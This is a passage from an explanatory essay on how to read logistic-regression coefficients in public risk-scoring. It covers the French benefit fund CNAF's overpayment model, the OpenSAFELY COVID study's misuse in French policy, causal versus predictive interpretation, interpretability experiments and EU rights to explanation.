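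The dispute continued in the journal *Epidemiology* with two letters, *Comment on Williamson et al. (OpenSAFELY)* by Westreich, Edwards and Van Smeden (2021) and *The Quest for Timely Insights into COVID-19* by Tennant and Murray (2021). In *Response to comments on Wiliamson et al. (OpenSAFELY)*, Williamson's team agreed that nobody should read the results causally. They wrote that they had never intended to estimate causal effects and had dropped the ambiguous term "risk factors". They aimed to describe who was dying of a new disease, which could help others design causal studies of one factor at a time.

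The reply is reasonable about findings such as the higher death rates among ethnic minorities, which called for urgent investigation. But in their 2020 letter, the critics had already asked what use a single ratio is if it has been adjusted for everything else and is neither causal nor part of a prediction. The reply doesn't answer that question for smoking. Describing who was dying requires the death rates of smokers and non-smokers, perhaps at the same age, and these can't be worked out from the ratio of 0.89.

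On 29 August 2020, the French government cut from eleven to four the number of conditions that entitled vulnerable workers to stay at home on partial unemployment pay. *Choice of Outcome in COVID-19 Studies and Implications for Policy* (Westreich, Edwards and colleagues, 2021) reports that the excluded groups included people with hypertension, chronic respiratory disease and chronic heart disease, and that the government cited only the English study in support.

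Of those three conditions, only hypertension had a ratio below 1 in the full model (0.89), so a causal misreading of the table can't explain the whole decision. Even the figure for hypertension was irrelevant to most workers. Williamson and colleagues had found that it varied sharply with age:

| Age | Hazard ratio for hypertension |
|---|---|
| 18 to 39 | 3.10 |
| 40 to 49 | 2.73 |
| 50 to 59 | 2.07 |
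| 60 to 69 | 1.32 |
| 70 to 79 | 0.94 |
| 80 and over | 0.73 |

Most deaths were among older people, so they dominated the overall 0.89. At working age, hypertension went with a higher risk.

The Conseil d'État suspended the new criteria on 15 October. According to its *Ordonnance du 15 octobre 2020* (2020), the health minister had only linked to the study and reproduced one of its graphs. The judge found that this did not explain all of the government's choices, in particular why diabetes and obesity counted only when a person over 65 had both. The minister also cited a French study on that point, but it contained only hypotheses. The court's press release, *Suspension des nouveaux critères de vulnérabilité au covid-19* (2020), adds that the earlier list applied again until the government made a new decision.

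The legal objection was that the criteria had to be consistent, so the government could not remove a condition as dangerous as one it kept. The judge did not rule on how to interpret adjusted coefficients. A minister who uses a published graph to meet that consistency standard still has to show that its figures measure the relevant danger.

### Protection and treatment hidden in the data

The study counted deaths in the whole population, including people who never caught the virus. Westreich and colleagues argue in their 2021 article that this was the wrong measure for deciding who could safely return to work. In their invented example, people with chronic respiratory disease are so careful that they catch the virus half as often as others, but they are four times as likely to die if they do. Their death rate in the population is therefore only twice as high (0.5 × 4 = 2). If the government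 sends them back to work because of that lower figure, they lose the protection their caution gave them, and their fourfold risk of death once infected becomes more relevant.

Williamson and colleagues found some evidence of this. When they ended the study on 6 April, before social distancing could have affected deaths, several hazard ratios were larger. They thought people at higher risk might have followed the distancing rules more closely.

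The same problem arose in a machine-learning project to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk of dying, so that hospitals could treat them as outpatients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* recounts that patients with asthma in the records were at lower risk than other patients, because hospitals had treated them quickly and aggressively. If a hospital had used the prediction to send patients with asthma home, they would have lost the treatment that had made their risk low.

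A logistic regression fitted to such records could give asthma a negative coefficient, and a larger sample would only make that estimate more precise. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, lists chest pain and heart disease among the other conditions that appeared to lower the risk from pneumonia. He considers the model correct for a health insurer but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. A doctor making that decision has to know what would happen if care changed, whereas an insurer wants to know how many patients will die under existing care.

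CNAF's data also reflect its existing work. When CNAF has applied a special deduction to someone's income after a change in their job situation, the odds ratio is 1.2 if this happened in the past year and 1 if it happened earlier. CNAF attributes the difference partly to regular data exchanges with the public employment service, which keep its information up to date. If CNAF took the odds ratio of 1 to mean that these files need little attention and ended the exchanges, errors could accumulate and the ratio would no longer be accurate.

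### Targeting by risk and targeting by effect

An agency can predict accurately who will have a bad outcome and still not know whom it can help. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, studied this with two experiments at the City University of New York. In 2017 and 2018, researchers sent randomly chosen students emails and text messages reminding them to renew their financial aid applications before a priority deadline. The control group received only the college's usual emails.

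In 2017, 37% of the control group renewed on time, and the reminders increased this by 6.4 percentage points. In 2018, the increase was 12.1 points. Because the extra messages were randomly assigned, these differences measure an effect of the reminders.

Athey and colleagues then asked which students a college should contact if it could contact only some of them. The best policy gave priority to students with intermediate chances of renewing and put those with the lowest chances last. Choosing the students most likely to renew worked less well, and choosing those least likely to renew did very poorly, even though they seem to need the most help. The researchers estimated that reminding half of the students under the best policy would have achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone in 2017, compared with 50% if the half were chosen at random. For the 25,167 students in that year's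 experiment, that means roughly 1,200 additional students renewing on time instead of 800.

The researchers' preferred model first predicts each student's chance of renewing without a reminder, then assumes that the reminder multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. Any fixed odds ratio like this produces the largest percentage-point gains for students with intermediate chances. The reminders also had a smaller effect on students who were no longer enrolled, which helps explain why some students barely responded.

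This simple model chose students better than a flexible machine-learning method that estimated each student's response directly, because the direct estimates were noisy. Athey and colleagues caution that the simple approach could fail where responses follow a different pattern. In another setting, the people at highest risk might benefit most. If a model is fitted only to past outcomes of people who didn't receive the intervention, an agency can't use it to find out who would benefit most.

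Ranking households by risk makes more sense for CNAF's inspections than for letters or phone calls meant to prevent mistakes. Inspections look for overpayments that already exist, so they are more likely to succeed with households that are likely to have one. Households with the highest scores might have such complicated circumstances that a reminder makes no difference, while a household with one new job and a moderate score might respond well. The Austrian employment service's plan to concentrate training on people with middling chances of finding work could have been right for similar reasons, but its coefficients predicted who would find work and did not estimate whom a course would help.

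### What would justify a causal reading

An agency first has to specify the change it intends to make. "The effect of in-work benefit above 250 euros" could mean the effect of cutting the benefit, simplifying the declaration or filling it in automatically. These changes would affect overpayments differently, and the 2.7 does not measure the effect of any one of them.

CNAF then needs a separate model for each effect. To estimate the total effect of receiving in-work benefit, it would include unstable earnings from before the claim and leave out quarterly declarations, which result from the claim. For the effect of having a child over 19, it would leave out the child's activity, because changes in activity are one way an older child leads to errors. Each of these models might predict overpayments less well than the current one, which CNAF could keep using to choose files.

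Since some confounders will always be missing, the analyst should calculate how strong they would have to be to change the conclusion. This is a sensitivity analysis. Suppose some unrecorded trait, such as very settled circumstances, multiplies the risk of an overpayment by R. If a share a of households with a guardian have the trait, and a share b of other households, the trait alone produces a risk ratio of:

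(1 + a(R − 1)) / (1 + b(R − 1))

If settled circumstances reduce the risk to a quarter, and 90% of households with a guardian have them compared with 30% of others, the formula gives 0.42. Dividing 0.3 by 0.42 leaves about 0.7 for the guardian's help, so it would reduce the risk by around 30% instead of 70%. This is approximate because the formula applies to ratios of probabilities and 0.3 is an odds ratio. To account for the whole 0.3, the trait would need to have a stronger influence. For example, it could cut the risk to a fifth and be present in all households with a guardian but only 20% of others. These differences would have to remain after the model had adjusted for income, benefits and changes in entitlement. The guardian's help therefore probably explains some of the low risk, but the data are compatible with a much smaller effect than CNAF's comment implies.

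Sometimes a change in policy provides better evidence. CNAF introduced pre-filled declarations in five local offices from October 2024 and elsewhere from March 2025, so it could compare how errors changed in the two groups. But the two dates are only five months apart, and an overpayment must last six months to be in the target. The five offices may also differ from the rest. CNAF would have to look at smaller or shorter errors to learn much from this comparison.

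A randomised trial would be more reliable. CNAF could randomly select half of all households, in one region or the whole country, and offer them help with declarations. It already inspects 6,000 random files a year, so a national trial would need no extra inspections. With about 3,000 inspected files in each half, CNAF would have nearly a nine in ten chance of detecting a fall in the rate of large overpayments from 18% to 15%. If it offered help only to recipients of in-work benefit, whose current rate is about 27%, only about 2,400 of the inspected files would be relevant, and the trial could reliably detect only a fall of five percentage points or more.

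The comparison should include everyone who was offered help, whether or not they accepted, because those who accept may be better organised than those who don't. CNAF could also compare the two halves at different levels of the risk score, to see whether the offer works best for the households with the highest scores. A single year's survey would give only a rough answer for each level, so CNAF would probably have to run the trial for several years before using it to decide whom to help first.

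## What do readers take from a coefficient table, and what should be published with it?

The fund's ethics committee heard in June 2025 that logistic regression is relatively simple and fully explainable, according to minutes from CNAF (2025). The head of a local office once made almost the opposite argument for an older version of the model, telling the ombudsman in a reply quoted by La Quadrature du Net that the algorithm was neutral because "no one can explain why a file is targeted". With the published coefficients, anyone who can do the calculation can now trace how a score was produced, but experiments suggest that even specialists find this hard.

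### What skilled readers can work out

In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024), Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues invited 101 AI researchers and practitioners at the bank JPMorgan to take a short test. They analysed the answers of 36 people who had completed the practice questions and enough of the rest. Participants saw the coefficients of a two-variable model, the values for one case and the model's output for it. One of the values then changed, and participants had to say whether the output would rise or fall, and by roughly how much. For the size of the change, they could choose 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or "I don't know".

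Each of the six questions came in two versions, one with a logistic model and one with a "linearised" copy whose coefficients add up directly to a probability. Participants judged the direction of the change correctly slightly more often with the linearised models, by 3 to 16 percentage points (a 95% interval). For the size of the change, the gap was 23 to 50 points. Most answers about the linearised models were correct. For the logistic models, the most common answer was "I don't know", followed by wrong answers.

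The longer version of *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) reprints the questionnaire, so readers can recalculate the answers. In one logistic model, raising a variable with a coefficient of 0.301 by 3.455 adds 1.04 to the raw score. This raises the output by 0.13 if it starts at 0.09, and by 0.17 if it starts at 0.69. In the linearised model, the same change in the variable adds 0.20 from either starting point.

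This example also shows a weakness in the test. The linearised model's change matches one of the answer choices almost exactly, while the logistic model's changes lie between two. Participants also didn't know which kind of model they were seeing, and the questionnaire encouraged them to use intuition. Someone who recognised a logistic regression and used a calculator would have done better. The test therefore probably exaggerates the difference, but many readers of CNAF's table are in a similar position. The table contains odds ratios without an intercept, and a real file has up to 17 variables instead of two.

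Participants did not feel the difference strongly. Their most common answer was that neither type of model was easier, though thirteen found the linearised models easier and only one preferred the logistic models. People can evidently misread a coefficient without noticing. For example, according to the minutes of CNAF's own committee, *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025), the risk of being in the target is multiplied by 2.9 for households that repeatedly correct their pre-filled income downwards. But 2.9 is an odds ratio, so it multiplies the odds, not the risk. The minutes record no objection, and CNAF repeated the mistake in its public note three months later.

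Coefficients can also distract readers from a model's errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model had two or eight variables, and only some participants could see its coefficients. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-variable model were best at working out what it would predict. But people who saw coefficients were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

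Neither study tested benefit inspectors, who know far more about their files than the participants knew about apartments. Still, the second result is a reason not to assume that a full list of coefficients will help an inspector spot a wrong score. Pointing out what is unusual about the file might help more.

### Replacing the curve with a straight line

A linearised additive model, as Dervovic and colleagues call their alternative, keeps the coefficients of a logistic regression but replaces the S-shaped curve with three straight pieces. The probability is 0 for raw scores below −2.6 and 1 for those above 2.6. Between these points it rises in a straight line:

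approximate probability = 0.5 + raw score / 5.2

Of all curves made of three straight pieces, this one has the smallest total squared distance from the logistic curve. An agency can use it without refitting its model, by dividing each coefficient by 5.2 to get its effect in probability. CNAF's odds ratio of 2.7 for in-work benefit above 250 euros a month becomes 19 percentage points, and the 1.9 for quarterly declarations becomes 12.

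For the household scored by hand at the start, with an invented intercept of −2, the approximation begins at 12%. Adding 12 and 19 points, which anyone can do in their head, gives 43%, while the logistic formula gives 41%.

Dervovic and colleagues measured how linearising affects model performance on 24 credit and bankruptcy datasets. They used the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. Linearising reduced the AUC by 0.003 or less for each type of model. The predicted probabilities also matched actual frequencies slightly less well, by about half a percentage point on average.

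The typical loss for plain logistic regression was 0.000, but this is less reassuring than it looks because on many of the datasets the original model had an AUC close to 0.5, the level of chance, and so had little accuracy to lose. On the Australian and Japanese credit data, where the original model predicted well, the loss was still small, at about 0.003.

The straight line is never more than seven percentage points from the logistic curve, but its largest errors are at the ends. It turns every probability below about 7% into 0 and every probability above about 93% into 1, which affected 47% of cases in the Australian data. A household with a 5% risk would see a score of zero, and households above 93% would all be tied, so CNAF could not rank them. CNAF could avoid the ties by ranking files with the logistic model and using the straight line only in explanations. It would have to tell readers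 that the points are approximate, and should give the exact figures for households near either end.

### What the law asks

A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the resulting case (C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*) that EU data protection law entitles such a person to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex mathematical formula does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step. The court suggested telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

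A published coefficient table is much closer to a formula than to the explanation the court described. But logistic regression makes it easy to produce the kind of comparison the court suggested. An agency can change one entry in a household's file, add up the coefficients again and tell the household what its score would have been. If other variables necessarily change with that entry, as with in-work benefit and quarterly declarations, the agency should change them too.

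This right applies to automated decisions, so it is uncertain whether it covers CNAF's scores. La Quadrature du Net lists the conditions the court set in its earlier Schufa judgment: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. CNAF argues that only an administrative act can be a decision. The plaintiffs reply that EU law has its own, broader definition that covers the score itself.

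The two sides also discuss whether inspectors can see the scores. La Quadrature du Net says it makes no difference if they can't, because their lists are in score order. It does matter for explanations, because an inspector who sees only a file's position on a list can't tell a household which variables put it there.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation. It applies when a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems significantly affects them in a way they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For a benefit check, that would include how the agency used the score, which a coefficient table cannot show. The 2024 text set a starting date of 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the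 rules for high-risk systems, in many cases until December 2027. Anyone relying on Article 86 would therefore need to check the version in force. It is also debatable whether a plain logistic regression counts as an AI system under the Act.

### What CNAF published, and what is missing

La Quadrature du Net (2022) asked CNAF for the exact definition of every variable in its model, along with each variable's coefficient, "écart-type" (presumably the standard error) and, if available, odds ratio. CNAF first supplied code with almost all the variable names hidden. In January 2026 it published far more, including four programs: one calculates the score from model 1, one looks for corrections to pre-filled income, one calculates the score from model 2, and one combines the two scores. Outsiders can use the odds ratios, category shares and raw rates in the accompanying table to find reversed signs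 and test many of CNAF's explanations.

The coefficient table still lacks the standard errors requested in 2022. CNAF's software would normally have produced them when it fitted the model, so adding them should take little work. The intervals in the table below come from the rough formula given earlier, so the true ones are probably somewhat wider.

| Category in model 1 | Files in sample | Odds ratio | Rough 95% interval |
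|---|---|---|---|
| In-work benefit above 250 euros a month | 840 | 2.7 | 2.3 to 3.2 |
| RSA above 560 euros a month | 480 | 1.8 | 1.5 to 2.2 |
| Family supplement at the standard rate | 240 | 1.4 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| RSA of 545 to 560 euros a month | 360 | 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.6 |
| One change in RSA entitlement | 600 | 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.3 |

The first two figures are reliable, but the last three are compatible with no increase. CNAF nevertheless treats them all as real differences. For example, it explains why the odds ratio is lower for an RSA of 545 to 560 euros (1.2) than for smaller amounts (1.3). These two odds ratios differ by only about half a standard error. The raw rates, 21% and 33%, are better evidence for CNAF's explanation. With a confidence interval beside each odds ratio, readers could see that such a small difference is a weak basis for an explanation.

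The note doesn't report how well the model predicts, either. According to the committee's minutes from October 2025, CNAF tested model 1 between April and July. Model 1 found more files in the target than the 2018 model did, and larger average overpayments, but the minutes contain no figures. In its January note, CNAF says it will compare the model's results with random selection and with choosing the households that receive the most in benefits. Anyone can understand a ranking by total benefits, so if it works nearly as well as the model, CNAF would have little reason to use 17 variables.

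The table also needs a note on the origin of the odds ratio of 2.9 for corrected income. CNAF fitted it to files from October 2021 to March 2023, but the first pre-filled declarations date from October 2024, so nobody in the sample could have corrected one. CNAF says it used the data behind pre-filling to estimate this coefficient. The "corrections" must therefore be cases in which people had declared less than those data showed, which happened repeatedly in 5% of files.

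According to the October minutes, real corrections are very rare and usually wrong. Someone who deliberately changes a figure on a pre-filled form may be different from someone who entered a wrong figure on a blank one. The odds ratio for real corrections could be higher or lower than 2.9, and CNAF can find out only by checking a random sample of households that have made them.

Readers also need to know who ends up with high scores. CNAF gave its committee figures for several groups, including their shares of the highest 5% of scores, but the January note describes this analysis only in words. CNAF plans to keep monitoring these shares and give the results to the committee, but the plan doesn't mention publishing them.

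### Explaining the categories

According to CNAF minutes, the committee's working group asked for documentation that recipients could understand. Its most specific advice was to explain or change the categories of the employment variable.

A couple in which only one person works illustrates the problem. If only the main claimant works, the household has an odds ratio of 1.3. If only the partner works, the household falls into "other situation", which has an odds ratio of 1. The same couple could therefore score 50% or 57%, depending on which of them is the main claimant.

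According to the minutes, CNAF's reason is that its information about partners recorded as out of work is often incomplete or out of date, whereas it seems to be more reliable when only the partner works. CNAF followed only part of the advice in the January table, which leaves this reason out. It gave a few examples of households in "other situation", ending with an ellipsis, and left the comment beside the category blank. For couples with a partner out of work, it mentioned the risk of an unreported job, but not why the opposite case is treated differently.

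In October, the full committee also asked for a single table covering both models and a reading note to make the tables easier to understand. CNAF provided the table and promised the note. The January document has a reading note explaining why some variables in a diagram are crossed out, but nothing in the document explains an odds ratio or a reference category.

### Testing the code against the table

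A clear table can still fail to match the program that scores people. Even CNAF's own documents differ in how they describe the variable with the odds ratio of 2.9. The table's label refers to "more than 2" declarations with a correction, while the comment beside it and the main text refer to at least two. The table and the text describe an average correction of more than 150 euros a month, but the October minutes describe 150 euros in each declaration.

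This may only be loose wording, but for a household with exactly two corrected declarations, it determines whether the odds are multiplied by 2.9 or left unchanged. Without the code, readers of the table also can't tell whether benefits of exactly 200 euros a month belong in the lowest band or the next one, or whether a child "over 19" includes a 19-year-old.

Comparing the coefficients in the code with the logarithms of the published odds ratios would reveal copying errors, but not whether the program applies each coefficient to the right households. To test that, CNAF could publish a set of invented files, each with its correct category for every variable, its raw score and its final score. Some files should fall exactly on category boundaries, and some should have missing values.

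Outsiders could then run the published programs on these files. An independent auditor should also run the files through the system CNAF uses, because it could differ from the published code. CNAF should repeat the test whenever it changes a program or a benefit rule, and on different dates during 2026 and early 2027, because the weights of the two models change every month.

### What an entry could look like

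CNAF says its published code shows the variables, their weights and how the model combines them. A useful entry would also help answer readers' other questions. Here is one for lone parents in the 2018 model, the only category in CNAF's tables for which the minutes also give shares of the highest scores. The odds ratio, sample share and raw rates come from the table on the Caf website.

| Item | Lone parent, 2018 model |
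|---|---|
| What the model predicts | An overpayment of at least 600 euros that lasts at least six months |
| Period of the data | October 2015 to March 2017 |
| Compared with | A couple with children whose file is otherwise identical |
| Odds ratio | 1.7 (rough 95% interval: 1.5 to 2.0) |
| Example with a low score | 6.6% as a couple with children, 10.7% as a lone parent |
| Example with a high score | 60% as a couple with children, 72% as a lone parent |
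| Share of sample | 18.4% |
| Raw rate | 18.7% of lone parents were in the target, compared with 6.6% of couples with children |
| Share of high scores | 43% of the highest 5%, 49% of the highest 1% |
| Causes | The 1.7 does not show what would happen to a family's risk if the parents separated |

The interval assumes a sample of 12,000 files, and CNAF should replace it with the one from its own fitted model. The two examples use convenient starting points. CNAF could instead choose a household with a typical score and another near the point on the list where checks become likely. It could also give the share of high scores for every category, since it scores every household. The period of the data matters because the model predates the 2019 reform of in-work benefit and the 2021 reform of housing aid, yet CNAF used it until the end of 2025.

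The last line of the entry is necessary because a separation would change the family's income and benefits as well as its family status, and the 1.7 doesn't include any effect those other changes have on the risk.

The working group worried that figures on lone parents' errors could revive an old controversy about a benefit for single parents, whose recipients were suspected of working undeclared or only pretending to live alone. That is a reasonable argument against publishing raw rates for lone parents, but an odds ratio of 1.7 on its own is at least as easy to misuse. CNAF could add that about 81% of the lone parents in the sample had no large, long overpayment, and that the target includes honest mistakes.

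Dervovic and colleagues recommend giving readers a way to confirm that they have understood an explanation correctly. CNAF could go further and test its entries before it publishes them. It could randomly choose a group from its roughly 700 sworn inspectors, give half of them the existing table and the other half the new entries, and ask how much a household's score would change if one variable were different. With about 95 people in each half, CNAF would have a four in five chance of detecting an improvement from 30% correct answers with the table to 50% with the entries. It should run the same test with recipients, who don't know the benefit rules as well and have more to lose from a misunderstanding.
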